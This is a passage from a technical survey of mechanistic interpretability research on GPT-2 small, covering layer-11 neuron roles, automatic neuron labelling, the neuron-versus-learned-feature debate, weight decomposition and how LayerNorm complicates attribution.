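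The March study shows that something like this happens in the real model. With all seven consensus neurons active, the block cut the average probability of the true token by 15%. Yet removing the block on those tokens raised perplexity by 10.1%, from 39.5 to 43.5. Removal raised perplexity at every level of consensus, including by 43.3% when none of the seven neurons were active. The April study also found that, with all seven active, the block moved the true token into first place 7,674 times and out of it 3,530 times.

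The block therefore improves both loss and accuracy on the tokens where it lowers the average probability most, so skipping it there would probably make the model worse. The number of active consensus neurons still predicts how much the block matters, with a fourfold difference between the extremes.

### How much the program explains

Zeroing 11.2123 changes perplexity by less than 0.1%, so it doesn't control which branch the block takes. Balogh accepts this and calls the program diagnostic, not causal. He compares the neuron to a display that counts votes, which can be removed without changing the election.

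Zeroing all 20 exception neurons raises perplexity from 31.79 to 32.44, an increase in loss of about 0.02 nats. In the March study, zeroing the whole block raised perplexity from 32.3 to 37.7, or about 0.15 nats. The 20 neurons account for roughly 13% of the block's effect. That is a lot for 0.65% of its neurons, but most of the effect must come from the opaque neurons, the consensus neurons or interactions among them. Nobody has replaced the 27 neurons with the program's rules to test how well the rules predict the neurons' outputs.

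The groups are less secure than the table of roles suggests. Balogh's evidence that the Core works as a unit is that its neurons are active on nearly the same tokens. In the closest pair, both neurons are active on 99.8% of the tokens where at least one is. But the Core neurons are active on 90–100% of exception tokens, and two unrelated neurons that were each active on 99.9% of tokens would reach the same figure. Accounts of neuron 11.2378 also conflict. Balogh lists it among the neurons that suppress wrong candidates, while Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, identify it as one of the strongest neurons that adjust overall confidence through LayerNorm, with little effect on which token ranks first.

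The two studies also count active neurons differently. In March, a neuron counted as active if its output was above 0.1. In April, the general rule also counted outputs below −0.1, which GELU produces for inputs between about −1.5 and −0.25. Under this rule, neuron 11.2123 is active on 70.9% of tokens, compared with 11.3% in March, and Balogh needed a separate, higher threshold to pick out the exceptions.

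This may be why the tokens with no active consensus neurons differ so much between the two studies. In March, they were mainly function words such as "the" and "to", whose next token was easy to predict. In April, paragraph breaks and rare pieces of words made up 27% of them, and function words were common among the tokens with the largest number of active consensus neurons. So it is unclear what the consensus neurons jointly detect.

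Balogh also searched layers 0 to 10 and found no similar structure. The highest overlap between two exception neurons there was 0.384, compared with 0.998 in layer 11. But the same automatic search found a highest overlap of only 0.123 in layer 11. Because the search missed the structure in the one layer known to have it, its results for the other layers are weak evidence that they lack the structure. The March study had found weaker versions of the consensus pattern in layers 0, 7, 8 and 10, and no pattern in layers 4 to 6.

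Tests on larger models haven't settled the matter either. The March study looked for the pattern in GPT-2 medium and large by testing neurons with the same index numbers, but neuron 2123 in one network doesn't correspond to neuron 2123 in another. Balogh's prediction that the last layer of any such model has this structure is still untested.

### Knowledge neurons and the recall of facts

Balogh also argues that layer 11 routes facts rather than storing them. The idea that single neurons store facts comes from Dai and colleagues, who described "knowledge neurons" in BERT, an older language model, in 2022. They found these neurons with integrated gradients, a method that raises a neuron's activation from zero to its normal value and adds up how strongly the increase affects the answer along the way.

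Balogh applied the method to layer 11 with 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons were among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, and all eight were among the 27 he had already named. If the neurons stored particular facts, "Paris" and "Jupiter" should depend on different ones. Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer in 17 cases, and by 8.0 percentage points on average over all the prompts. This is good evidence that these neurons don't store the facts. They push towards common words, which lowers the probability of the right answer.

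A second test checked whether the opaque neurons could produce the answers to 160 factual prompts by themselves. Their combined output put the right token in the top ten for only 18 prompts. Layer 11 can apparently complete a phrase with very few possible endings, since the neurons' top token after "300,000 km per" was " second". But it doesn't supply the capital of France. The neurons ranked " Paris" 6,092nd on a prompt about France for which the full model ranked it fifth.

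These tests don't establish Balogh's conclusion that the facts reach layer 11 through attention. The residual stream entering the layer also contains the outputs of eleven earlier MLP blocks. In one of his examples, about the 1969 landing, " moon" overtakes " planet" at the layer 10 MLP. Ablating attention heads lowered the probability of the right answers by 1.4 points on average, but a head may be carrying a fact that an earlier MLP retrieved at another position.

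A 2023 study by Geva and colleagues, which Balogh discusses, found that MLP blocks in the middle layers promote the right answer during factual recall. Balogh explains the difference by saying that middle layers have to build up a candidate, while layer 11 receives a nearly complete prediction and only corrects it. His layer-by-layer measurements fit this. Using a separate trained reader for the residual stream, he found that the true next token ranked first for 12.6% of tokens after layer 4, 34.9% after layer 9 and 39.0% at the end. However, those figures cover all tokens and combine the effects of heads and MLPs.

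If this explanation is right, it also weakens Balogh's suggestion that ROME, a method that edits facts by changing MLP weights, alters routing and not stored facts. Meng and colleagues designed ROME to edit a middle layer, so results from layer 11 can't show what it changes.

In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026), Balogh replaced the MLP blocks in layers 10 to 14 of GPT-2 medium with linear maps, which have no neurons that switch on and off. After 50 steps of fine-tuning per layer, perplexity was the same as before, at 27.17, but it rose to 46.71 when twelve layers were replaced. The experiment doesn't rule out recall in the middle layers, because fine-tuning let the rest of the model adapt and a linear map can also link a subject to an attribute. Losing a few thousand rare facts would also hardly change perplexity on ordinary text.

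There is fair evidence that most facts in GPT-2 small don't come from the last MLP block, but there is no neuron-by-neuron account of where they do come from.

### Automatic labels

The existing descriptions of the thousands of neurons outside these studies are mostly automatic. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write a short label for each neuron from examples of its activations. A model then used the label to predict the neuron's activations on text, and the label's score measured how well the predictions matched the actual activations.

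The well-known results are for GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, which has 307,200 neurons. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of them (about 0.3%) had labels scoring at least 0.8, and that the vast majority of labels scored poorly. It described most of the neurons with good labels as "not very interesting". *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the most confident labels more strictly. It tested whether each neuron was active on all texts about the labelled concept and on no others, and whether changing the neuron changed how the model handled the concept. Even these labels had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

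OpenAI also released labels for GPT-2 small, but it used a different method to produce them, so the results are hard to compare with those for XL, according to SourcePulse's *automated-interpretability by openai*, a summary of the code and data. The 0.3% figure therefore can't be applied to the small model.

Neuronpedia, a website for browsing neurons and features, has more recent labels for GPT-2 small. Its page for the first neuron, 0.0, has two. GPT-4 Turbo's label is "words that indicate personal names or locations", while GPT-5's describes mentions of a particular basketball player and runs of repeated numerals. Neither label has a score, so a reader can't tell which is better, or whether the neuron responds to all of these things.

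### What it would cost to label every neuron

An AI agent can do more than read examples. In 2026, Parkhamchuk and Payne reported on one that forms a hypothesis about a feature, writes texts that should and shouldn't activate it, and changes the feature's activation to see what the model then writes. It cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. At those prices, labelling all 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 small would cost about $14,000 to $63,000:

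36,864 × $0.39 = $14,377

36,864 × $1.70 = $62,669

This is a rough guide because the agent worked on sparse autoencoder features from another model, Gemma-2-2B. Neurons may need longer investigations if they have more unrelated triggers than the features do.

Simpler methods are far cheaper. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 from examples alone would cost $1,300 to $8,500, depending on the model that wrote the labels. At that rate, labelling every neuron in GPT-2 small would cost $32 to $209. The agent's extra work also didn't improve the scores. Its labels averaged 81.6% on 27 features, compared with 83.8% for labels written in one step.

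The scores may be part of the problem. Human experts who also tried to cover each feature's weaker activations averaged only 67.6%. For one feature, the label "the phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% on one of the tests, while a fuller human label that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the model doing the scoring has trouble applying a label with several conditions. A team that paid for 36,864 high-scoring labels might therefore get simple descriptions of each neuron's strongest activations, which make up less than 2% of the total.

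One short label is also a poor fit for a neuron with several roles. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) groups the texts that strongly activate a neuron by meaning. It found an average of 2.2 to 5.5 groups per neuron across selected layers of three newer models. It didn't test GPT-2, but if GPT-2 Small's neurons are similar, labeling them all would take roughly 80,000 to 200,000 labels.

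The labels would also not reliably describe what the neurons do to the output. About 15% of the features that Parkhamchuk and Payne examined were better explained by the tokens they predicted than by the text that activated them, and the automatic methods got these wrong. The problem could be worse in the late layers of GPT-2 small if prediction and suppression neurons are as common there as in GPT-2 medium. OpenAI's example is a neuron that activates on full stops. It might be preparing for a capital letter or counting sentences, and the label "full stops" would be correct in both cases.

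Labels written from examples also leave out why a neuron is active. Each label describes only one neuron, so accurate labels for the ten main layer 10 neurons in the greater-than circuit wouldn't show that the neurons together favour years after the one in the prompt.

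## Neurons or learned features as the parts to explain

When labels for single neurons explain little, the model's rule may be complicated, or neurons may be the wrong parts to describe. Researchers have proposed three kinds of part. Neurons are built into the model, which has 36,864 of them. Learned features are the directions that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or transcoder finds, and the researcher decides how many to look for. Weight decomposition splits the weight matrices into simple pieces. Learned features became the usual choice after 2023 because of an argument about superposition. Several researchers challenged that argument in late 2026.

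### The argument from superposition

The argument has five premises:

1. Text contains more things worth tracking than a layer has neurons. GPT-2 small has 3,072 per layer, and the names of well-known people alone could use them up.
2. The model represents each of these things, or features, by adding a vector in a particular direction, with a longer vector for a stronger signal.
3. Each feature is absent from most tokens.
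4. A space with hundreds of dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions.
5. Storing extra features in overlapping directions lowers the loss by more than the resulting errors raise it.

The third and fourth premises work together. Two random directions in the 768-dimensional residual stream typically have a dot product of about 1/√768, or 0.036. If k other features are active at strength 1, they typically add a stray signal of √(k/768) to a reading of one feature. With 20 active features this is 0.16, which is small compared with the reading of 1 when the feature is present. With 768 it would be about 1, so the reading would be useless.

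If all five premises hold for an MLP layer, most features can't have a dedicated neuron, so neurons must be polysemantic. A researcher then needs a dictionary with more entries than the layer has neurons.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other reasons a neuron might respond to unrelated things. In the simplest case, the features are perpendicular but don't line up with the neurons. Suppose two neurons hold (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, where a and b are the values of two features. Both neurons respond to both features, but this isn't superposition because there are no more features than neurons. Adding the neurons' values gives √2a and subtracting them gives √2b, so both features can be recovered exactly.

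Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, disputes the premise that a direction has one meaning. He trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different lengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but together steer towards an unrelated one. He searched for vectors with these effects, so the results show that a model can respond to directions in this way, but not how often it does so on ordinary text.

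Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, accepts something like superposition in the residual stream but doubts it in the neurons. She argues that the stream needs compression much more and that overlap everywhere would cause too much noise. The first reason fits GPT-2 small, whose neurons far outnumber the stream's dimensions. If she is right, a researcher might need a dictionary of learned features to read the stream but not to divide up an MLP block.

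### What learned features add in GPT-2 small

The main evidence from GPT-2 small is in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, where Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream after layer 8. Their SAEs keep only the k most active features for each token and set the rest to zero.

One test asked whether the SAEs had found features that people would expect. For each of 61 yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment is positive, the test used the single feature that best predicted the answer. The features did substantially better than the 768 coordinates of the stream.

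Another test measured how widely a feature affects the output. They ablated one feature at a time and recorded the change in every logit at that token and the next 15. If v is the list of changes, the effective number of logits affected is:

(Σ|vᵢ|)² / Σvᵢ²

This measure gives 100 if an ablation changes 100 logits equally and leaves the others alone. It was 10–14% of all the logits for the features, compared with 60% for a coordinate of the residual stream. The 60% is close to what a random direction would give. A feature therefore has a more specific effect than a coordinate, though 10% of the vocabulary is still about 5,000 tokens.

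Both tests compare features with coordinates of the residual stream, not with MLP neurons, so they don't show that features are better than neurons.

Transcoders have a further advantage for tracing circuits. An SAE feature that passes through an MLP block affects thousands of neurons, each with its own GELU curve, so its effect on a later feature changes with the rest of the input. With transcoders in place of the blocks, and LayerNorm left aside, the direct contribution of an earlier feature j to a later feature i is:

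fⱼ(x) × (dⱼ · eᵢ)

Transcoder feature j contributes fⱼ(x)(dⱼ · eᵢ) to the input of feature i, where fⱼ(x) is how active feature j is, dⱼ is the vector it writes and eᵢ is the vector that feature i reads. Only fⱼ(x) depends on the text, so if dⱼ · eᵢ is 0.4, an activation of 3 always contributes 1.2. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, 2024) uses this separation to study the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small. On models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and how easily people could interpret the features.

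The fixed factor can mislead, however. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even perfect features would have to share the low-dimensional residual stream, which creates connections between unrelated features. A feature for Canada and one for closing brackets might have a dot product of 0.4 and never be active in the same text. Someone reading the weights would see a strong link that the model never uses.

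### Splitting, absorption and error

The number of features depends on the size of the SAE's dictionary. A small SAE might have one feature for years, a larger one might have a feature for each decade, and a still larger one might have a feature for each year, a pattern called feature splitting. All three descriptions can be accurate, but they divide the model into different numbers of parts, and no size is obviously right.

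Absorption is a related fault, in which a general feature fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover. It happens because training encourages the use of few features. Suppose training adds a penalty of 1 for each active feature. Representing " 1945" with separate "year" and "Second World War" features incurs a penalty of 2. A single " 1945" feature that includes the year direction incurs a penalty of 1, so training favours switching the "year" feature off on that token. The "year" label would still look right, because every example that activates the feature would be a year. But a researcher who ablated the feature to find out what the model does with years would not remove the year information from " 1945".

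Features also fail to reproduce part of each activation. Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the error as their SAEs grew, and the curves fit substantially better when they levelled off above zero. They suggest that some of the remaining error may be unstructured noise, which no dictionary could capture. Circuit studies often include the remainder as an error term, and when that term is important, it marks a step that nobody has explained. The effect of these errors on the model's loss is a separate question.

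Retraining a dictionary can also give different features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random seed. With about 32,000 features in each transcoder, 9,800 in one had a close match in the other. With a million features, the number rose only to 22,000, or about 2% of the dictionary. Many of the matched features were copies of single neurons, which suggests that neurons are worth re-examining as the parts to explain.

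### The reopened case for neurons

Neurons looked like poor units partly because researchers had not compared features with the neurons themselves. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, noticed that earlier circuit studies represented an MLP block by the coordinates of its output, not by its hidden neurons. Those coordinates have no special status, because rotating them and adjusting the other weights to match would leave the computation essentially unchanged. The neurons can't be rotated in this way, since each passes separately through a nonlinear function such as GELU.

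Arora and colleagues tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". They scored each neuron by how much its activation differed between the singular and plural prompts, multiplied by how strongly it affected the logit difference. They kept the highest-scoring neurons and fixed the rest at their average activations. Circuits made of neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. With a better estimate of each neuron's effect, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the behaviour, making the circuits as small as those built from SAE features.

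A small circuit can still consist of parts that nobody can describe. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that people can describe most of these parts. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, had helped find the image-model circuit that first persuaded many researchers of superposition. That circuit seemed to store a car feature across neurons for dogs in a way that let later neurons recover it. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination.

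His main figures for language models come from preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B. He counts each neuron as two poles, one for positive and one for negative activations. About 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In his account, many apparently unrelated triggers grew from an original one. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". That neuron's triggers look arbitrary to someone who hasn't seen the steps between them.

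Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be before it no longer counts. The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLP blocks. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those blocks raised the loss by 2.9%. Written descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which is easier to rule out than text that almost fits the description. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it. This is close to the replacement test that the invented year neuron failed, but it covers only strong activations.

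Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined neurons' outputs. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It has two unrelated roles if judged by its triggers, but only one if judged by its output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This does not show that each neuron has a single role overall, since a neuron could contribute different concepts on different occasions.

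Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that the best unit may depend on the layer. They examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They called a feature a neuron feature if both the vector it reads and the vector it writes closely match those of one neuron. In late layers, neuron features typically accounted for about half or more of all feature activations. In the early layers of Gemma 3 4B, they accounted for almost none.

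Learned features also did better on two-word phrases. For 75.6% of 1,500 phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself, while for single neurons the share was close to zero. This is consistent with Pythia, whose early layers detect "social security" with a combination of neurons. If GPT-2 small is similar, neurons may be good units for studying how its late layers adjust predictions but poor ones for studying how its early layers build words and phrases.

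### How many neurons a token needs

A reply to Goodfire tested whether the sparsity holds in other models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number:

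| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. These numbers are compatible with Cammarata's claim about single neurons, because a larger model may do more computation on each token with neurons that are each easy to describe. But even if every neuron had a perfect label, someone explaining one prediction by the smallest Gemma 3 would still have to say how 14,000 of them combine.

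The mixture-of-experts design may also make neurons look more selective than they are. Each expert receives only some of the tokens, so its neurons may respond to a narrow range of inputs partly because the model has already sorted the tokens. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective as the model's own sorting did. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model.

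Another objection is that a description that works on familiar text might fail on the unusual inputs for which people most want explanations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the descriptions would hold on gibberish, on prompts designed to break a model's rules, or on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself.

### Gated neurons and GPT-2 small

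The recent studies of neurons in language models used newer models whose neurons have a different form. A gated neuron reads the normalised stream x with two vectors and multiplies the results:

a = SiLU(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^−z)

A GPT-2 neuron reads the stream with only one vector. The multiplication in a gated neuron lets it require two things at once. Suppose one reading measures evidence for a year and the other measures evidence for an open bracket. The gated neuron's activation is 8.6 when both readings are 3, and zero when they are 6 and 0. A GELU neuron that adds the two readings and subtracts 4 gets an input of 2 in both cases, so its activation is 1.95 and it can't distinguish a year in brackets from very strong evidence of a year alone. This may make GPT-2's neurons less selective, although a model could avoid the problem by limiting how strong each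 kind of evidence gets.

The two poles don't apply to GPT-2 small either. A gated neuron can have a large negative activation, which makes it write the opposite of its usual vector. GELU never goes below about −0.17, so a GPT-2 neuron has at most one strong pole. Cammarata's 90% of poles therefore can't be converted into a share of GPT-2 small's neurons.

Still, the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small supports the findings of the newer studies, because it depends on fairly few of the neurons in layer 10. However, those neurons produce the right pattern only in combination.

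No direct comparison of neurons and learned features across GPT-2 small has turned up. The sparsity test could be a first step. A researcher would run the model on web text, leave out the first position, keep the neurons that write the longest vectors on each token, and hold the others at their averages. Averages are safer than zeros because zeroing would remove thousands of slightly negative GELU outputs, which can add up. The test would measure how many neurons are needed to keep the loss below 3.21, which is 2.9% above 3.12. The smallest Gemma 3 is a convenient comparison because the published figures imply that it has about 37,000 neurons, almost the same number as GPT-2 small. If GPT-2 small also needed about 14,000, that would average nearly 1,200 of the 3,072 in each layer.

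The next step would be to train two transcoders on each MLP block from different seeds and count the features that appear in both and match a single neuron. Matching is simpler in GPT-2 small than in gated models because each neuron has only one input vector. The researcher would then replace each block with its 64 most active neurons, and separately with 64 transcoder features, and compare how much the predictions change. Both versions should get the same small correction to their output. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons with such a correction preserved Gemma's predictions better than transcoders did, even though the neurons reproduced the block's output less accurately.

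Finally, people would describe a random sample of neurons and features from each layer, then predict their activations, including weak ones, on new text. If late neurons did as well as features on all these tests, there would be little reason to train a dictionary for the late layers. If they preserved the model's predictions but were hard to describe, they would be the parts the model uses, even though people could not understand them separately.

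### Pieces of the weights

Weight decomposition doesn't assume that either neurons or directions in the activations are the right parts. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece reads one direction, v_c, and writes another, u_c. It can involve many neurons or several attention heads. The pieces are trained to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input.

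In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) tried an early version on GPT-2 small. They used two sentences that the model completes correctly, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", and found 96 active pieces. Two in MLP 0 were active only on "obe" and "Bryant", and one was active only on "Woods". Removing the directions of one athlete's pieces from the original weights made the right sport much less likely for that athlete and had little effect on the other.

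Christensen and Smith suggest that the model may store such facts as early as its first MLP block. But MLP 0 also helps turn tokens into the form that later layers use, so removing a direction there might stop the model from recognising the athlete. Testing other facts about Bryant, such as his team, would help separate the two explanations. If the model got those wrong too, the piece would be part of how it identifies him. Two sentences also can't show whether the same pieces would reappear in a decomposition based on ordinary text.

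In May 2026, Goodfire published a stricter method that it did apply to ordinary text, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026). The method requires the output to stay the same when any combination of the supposedly unneeded pieces is removed. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. A test that removes all the supposedly unneeded pieces together could wrongly discard both, because their effects cancel, but removing only one shifts the logit by 5. There are too many combinations to try them all, so training searches for the ones that change the output most.

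Braun and colleagues report that the resulting pieces are about as interpretable as transcoder features and split less. They also applied the method to attention, where they found computations spread over several heads, and used the pieces to edit how the model predicts emoticons. Linsefors reports that the MLP blocks have fewer live pieces than neurons and takes this as evidence against superposition there. The decomposed model has 67 million parameters and four layers and was trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. GPT-2 small has nearly twice as many parameters and three times as many layers.

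## What LayerNorm does to an explanation

Attention heads and MLP neurons all read the residual stream through a LayerNorm. GPT-2 small has 25 of them, one before each of its 24 blocks and one before the logits. For a stream x of 768 numbers, each LayerNorm computes:

LN(x) = γ(x − μ)/σ + β, where σ = √(Σₕ(xₕ − μ)²/768 + ε)

Here μ is the mean of the 768 numbers, γ and β are learned, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Researchers can fold γ, β and the subtraction of the mean into the neighbouring weights, but not the division by the scale, σ, because σ depends on the outputs of all earlier components.

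### Why the parts don't add up

Suppose the stream has only three numbers and two components write to it. Component A always writes (2, −1, −1), and component B writes different amounts. Leaving γ, β and ε aside:

| B writes | Stream | Scale σ | First number after LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2, −1, −1) | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (0, 1, −1) | (2, 0, −2) | 1.63 | 1.22 |
| (0, 4, −4) | (2, 3, −5) | 3.56 | 0.56 |

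B doesn't write to the first number, but increasing B's output lowers that number's value after LayerNorm from 1.22 to 0.56. A's effect on later layers therefore depends on how much B writes.

The usual shortcut is to record σ during a normal run and treat it as a constant. In the last row, this credits A with 0.56 and B with nothing, and the two add up correctly. This describes well what each component contributed at that scale, but it wrongly implies that removing B would leave the first number at 0.56, when it would actually rise to 1.41.

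In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error at the final LayerNorm. They subtracted each head's output from the final stream, recalculated the scale, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the fixed-scale estimate. In GPT-2 small, the average error was 49% of the average true effect. Some of that error may be harmless, because a new scale can shift all the logits by the same amount, which doesn't change any probability. The fixed-scale estimate may therefore work better for differences between logits, such as " Mary" minus " John".

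Holding the scale fixed can also be the better choice, because it removes the self-repair that comes from rescaling. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) recommends it so that this self-repair doesn't hide a component's importance. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) fixed every scale in GPT-2 small while ablating the name movers. The backup heads still showed 81% of their usual growth, so most of their response doesn't come from rescaling. They also became easier to tell apart from other heads.

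### Removing LayerNorm by fine-tuning

A more drastic step is to replace σ with one constant for all tokens, which makes LayerNorm linear. The scale varies little between tokens, except at end-of-text markers and at the first position, where the vector is very large. Even so, *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) found that replacing every scale at once broke GPT-2 small beyond repair. The loss became undefined or stayed far above 20, much higher than the loss from giving every token equal probability.

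Heimersheim instead replaced the scales with constants in stages while fine-tuning the model on OpenWebText. He split the LayerNorm before each attention block into one for the queries and keys and one for the values, because the values were more sensitive to the change. He used a second constant for the first position and end-of-text markers, and removed this special treatment last. Baroni and colleagues replaced the scales in almost the same order, but more quickly. They also added a penalty to the loss when tokens' scales differed from the average, to keep the fine-tuning stable.

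| What they removed | Training steps, Heimersheim's best run | Training steps, Baroni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm before the MLPs, layers 0 to 11 | 200–420 | 20–42 |
| LayerNorm for queries and keys, layers 0 to 11 | 440–660 | 44–66 |
| LayerNorm for values, layers 0 to 11 | 680–1,010 | 68–101 |
| Final LayerNorm | 1,040 | 104 |
| Exception for end-of-text markers | 1,060 | None |
| Exception for the first position | 1,160 | None |
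| End of fine-tuning | 1,200 | 300 |

Each step used about half a million tokens, so the two runs used about 590 million and 157 million tokens. Baroni and colleagues also removed LayerNorm from the three larger GPT-2 models, using about 413 million tokens for GPT-2 XL.

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) removed the LayerNorms together in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*. They mixed the normal output with a fixed linear version and gradually moved all the weight to the linear one.

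Fine-tuning on OpenWebText lowers the loss there even when LayerNorm stays in place, so the fair comparison is with a model that had the same fine-tuning and kept its LayerNorms:

| Version of GPT-2 small | Loss with LayerNorm | Loss after removal | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heimersheim | 2.966 | 3.000 | 0.034 |
| Baroni and colleagues | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| Kanavalau and colleagues, all removed | 3.013 | 3.069 | 0.056 |
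| Kanavalau and colleagues, final one kept | 3.013 | 3.058 | 0.046 |

These increases raise perplexity by about 3% to 7%. In the larger models, Baroni and colleagues found loss increases of 0.025 for Medium, 0.014 for Large and 0.025 for XL. Fine-tuning for longer didn't close the gap. The gap is small but not trivial. Heimersheim estimated that shrinking a model from 117 million to 93 million parameters would raise loss by roughly 0.05.

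Performance was less reliable on unfamiliar text. On the Pile, the average loss of GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm was 130, because of three sequences out of 10,000. They contained tokens or combinations of tokens, such as tabs after line breaks, that were missing from OpenWebText. On individual tokens, the loss reached the millions. LayerNorm gives the final vector a nearly fixed length, which limits how large the logits can become. Without it, an abnormally long vector can produce enormous logits that put nearly all the probability on the wrong token.

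### Whether attribution became more accurate

Removing LayerNorm made the step from the final residual stream to the logits linear, so the error of direct logit attribution necessarily fell from 49% to zero.

It didn't improve attribution patching, a quick approximation to activation patching. Activation patching needs a separate run for every activation tested. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward run, by multiplying each activation's change by the slope of the output:

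estimated effect = slope × (activation in the good run − activation in the spoiled run)

The estimate is poor when the output doesn't change linearly, and researchers had suspected LayerNorm of causing much of the error. Baroni and colleagues tested this with 480 prompts for the name task, patching the residual stream before each layer. The estimates were about as inaccurate without LayerNorm as with it. The softmax in attention and the GELU activations in the MLP blocks are more likely sources of the error.

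### Why removal doesn't show that the original ignores LayerNorm

The experiments show that a model with GPT-2 small's architecture can predict text nearly as well without LayerNorm, but the released GPT-2 small may still use it. Fine-tuning can change any of the model's weights, so the new model may do some of what LayerNorm did in another way, or may have stopped doing it. Heimersheim says no one knows whether findings about the new model apply to the original. He takes the easy recovery as a sign that the usual shortcut probably doesn't hide much important behaviour, but stresses that the original doesn't work with constant scales without fine-tuning.

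In GPT-2 medium, the length of the first position's vector grows to about 3,600 with LayerNorm but stays between about 300 and 500 without it. Someone studying attention sinks in the model without LayerNorm would therefore be studying a different mechanism.

Baroni and colleagues first concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". In the later version of their paper, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, they claimed only that LayerNorm is not essential for comparable performance in these models, which is all the evidence supports.

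### Neurons that change confidence through the scale

The clearest known use of LayerNorm in the original model is by a few neurons in layer 11. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues called them entropy neurons because they change the entropy of the predictions, −Σ p ln p, which is higher when the probability is spread over more tokens. Stolfo and colleagues worked out how these neurons change the entropy.

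Researchers found six neurons in GPT-2 small that have large output weights but little direct effect on which tokens the model favours. Training penalised large weights, so these neurons probably have a less visible use.

These neurons write to directions in the stream that have almost no direct effect on the logits. Stolfo and colleagues found them using singular value decomposition, which splits the table that produces the logits into 768 perpendicular directions and measures how strongly each affects the logits. The strength drops almost to zero at around the 755th direction, leaving about a dozen with very little direct effect. Writing to these directions still makes the stream longer, which increases σ and shrinks all the logits.

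Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, and an entropy neuron doubles the scale:

| Token | Probability before | Probability after | Loss if correct, before | Loss if correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 87% | 67% | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Second | 12% | 24% | 2.14 | 1.41 |
| Third | 2% | 9% | 4.14 | 2.41 |

The ranking of the tokens doesn't change. The model loses a little when its first choice is right and gains much more when that choice is wrong, so the neuron works as a hedge.

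To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set one neuron at a time to its average activation and measured the absolute change in loss. They then repeated the ablation with the final scale held at its original value:

share of the effect through LayerNorm = 1 − (change with the scale fixed)/(change with the scale free)

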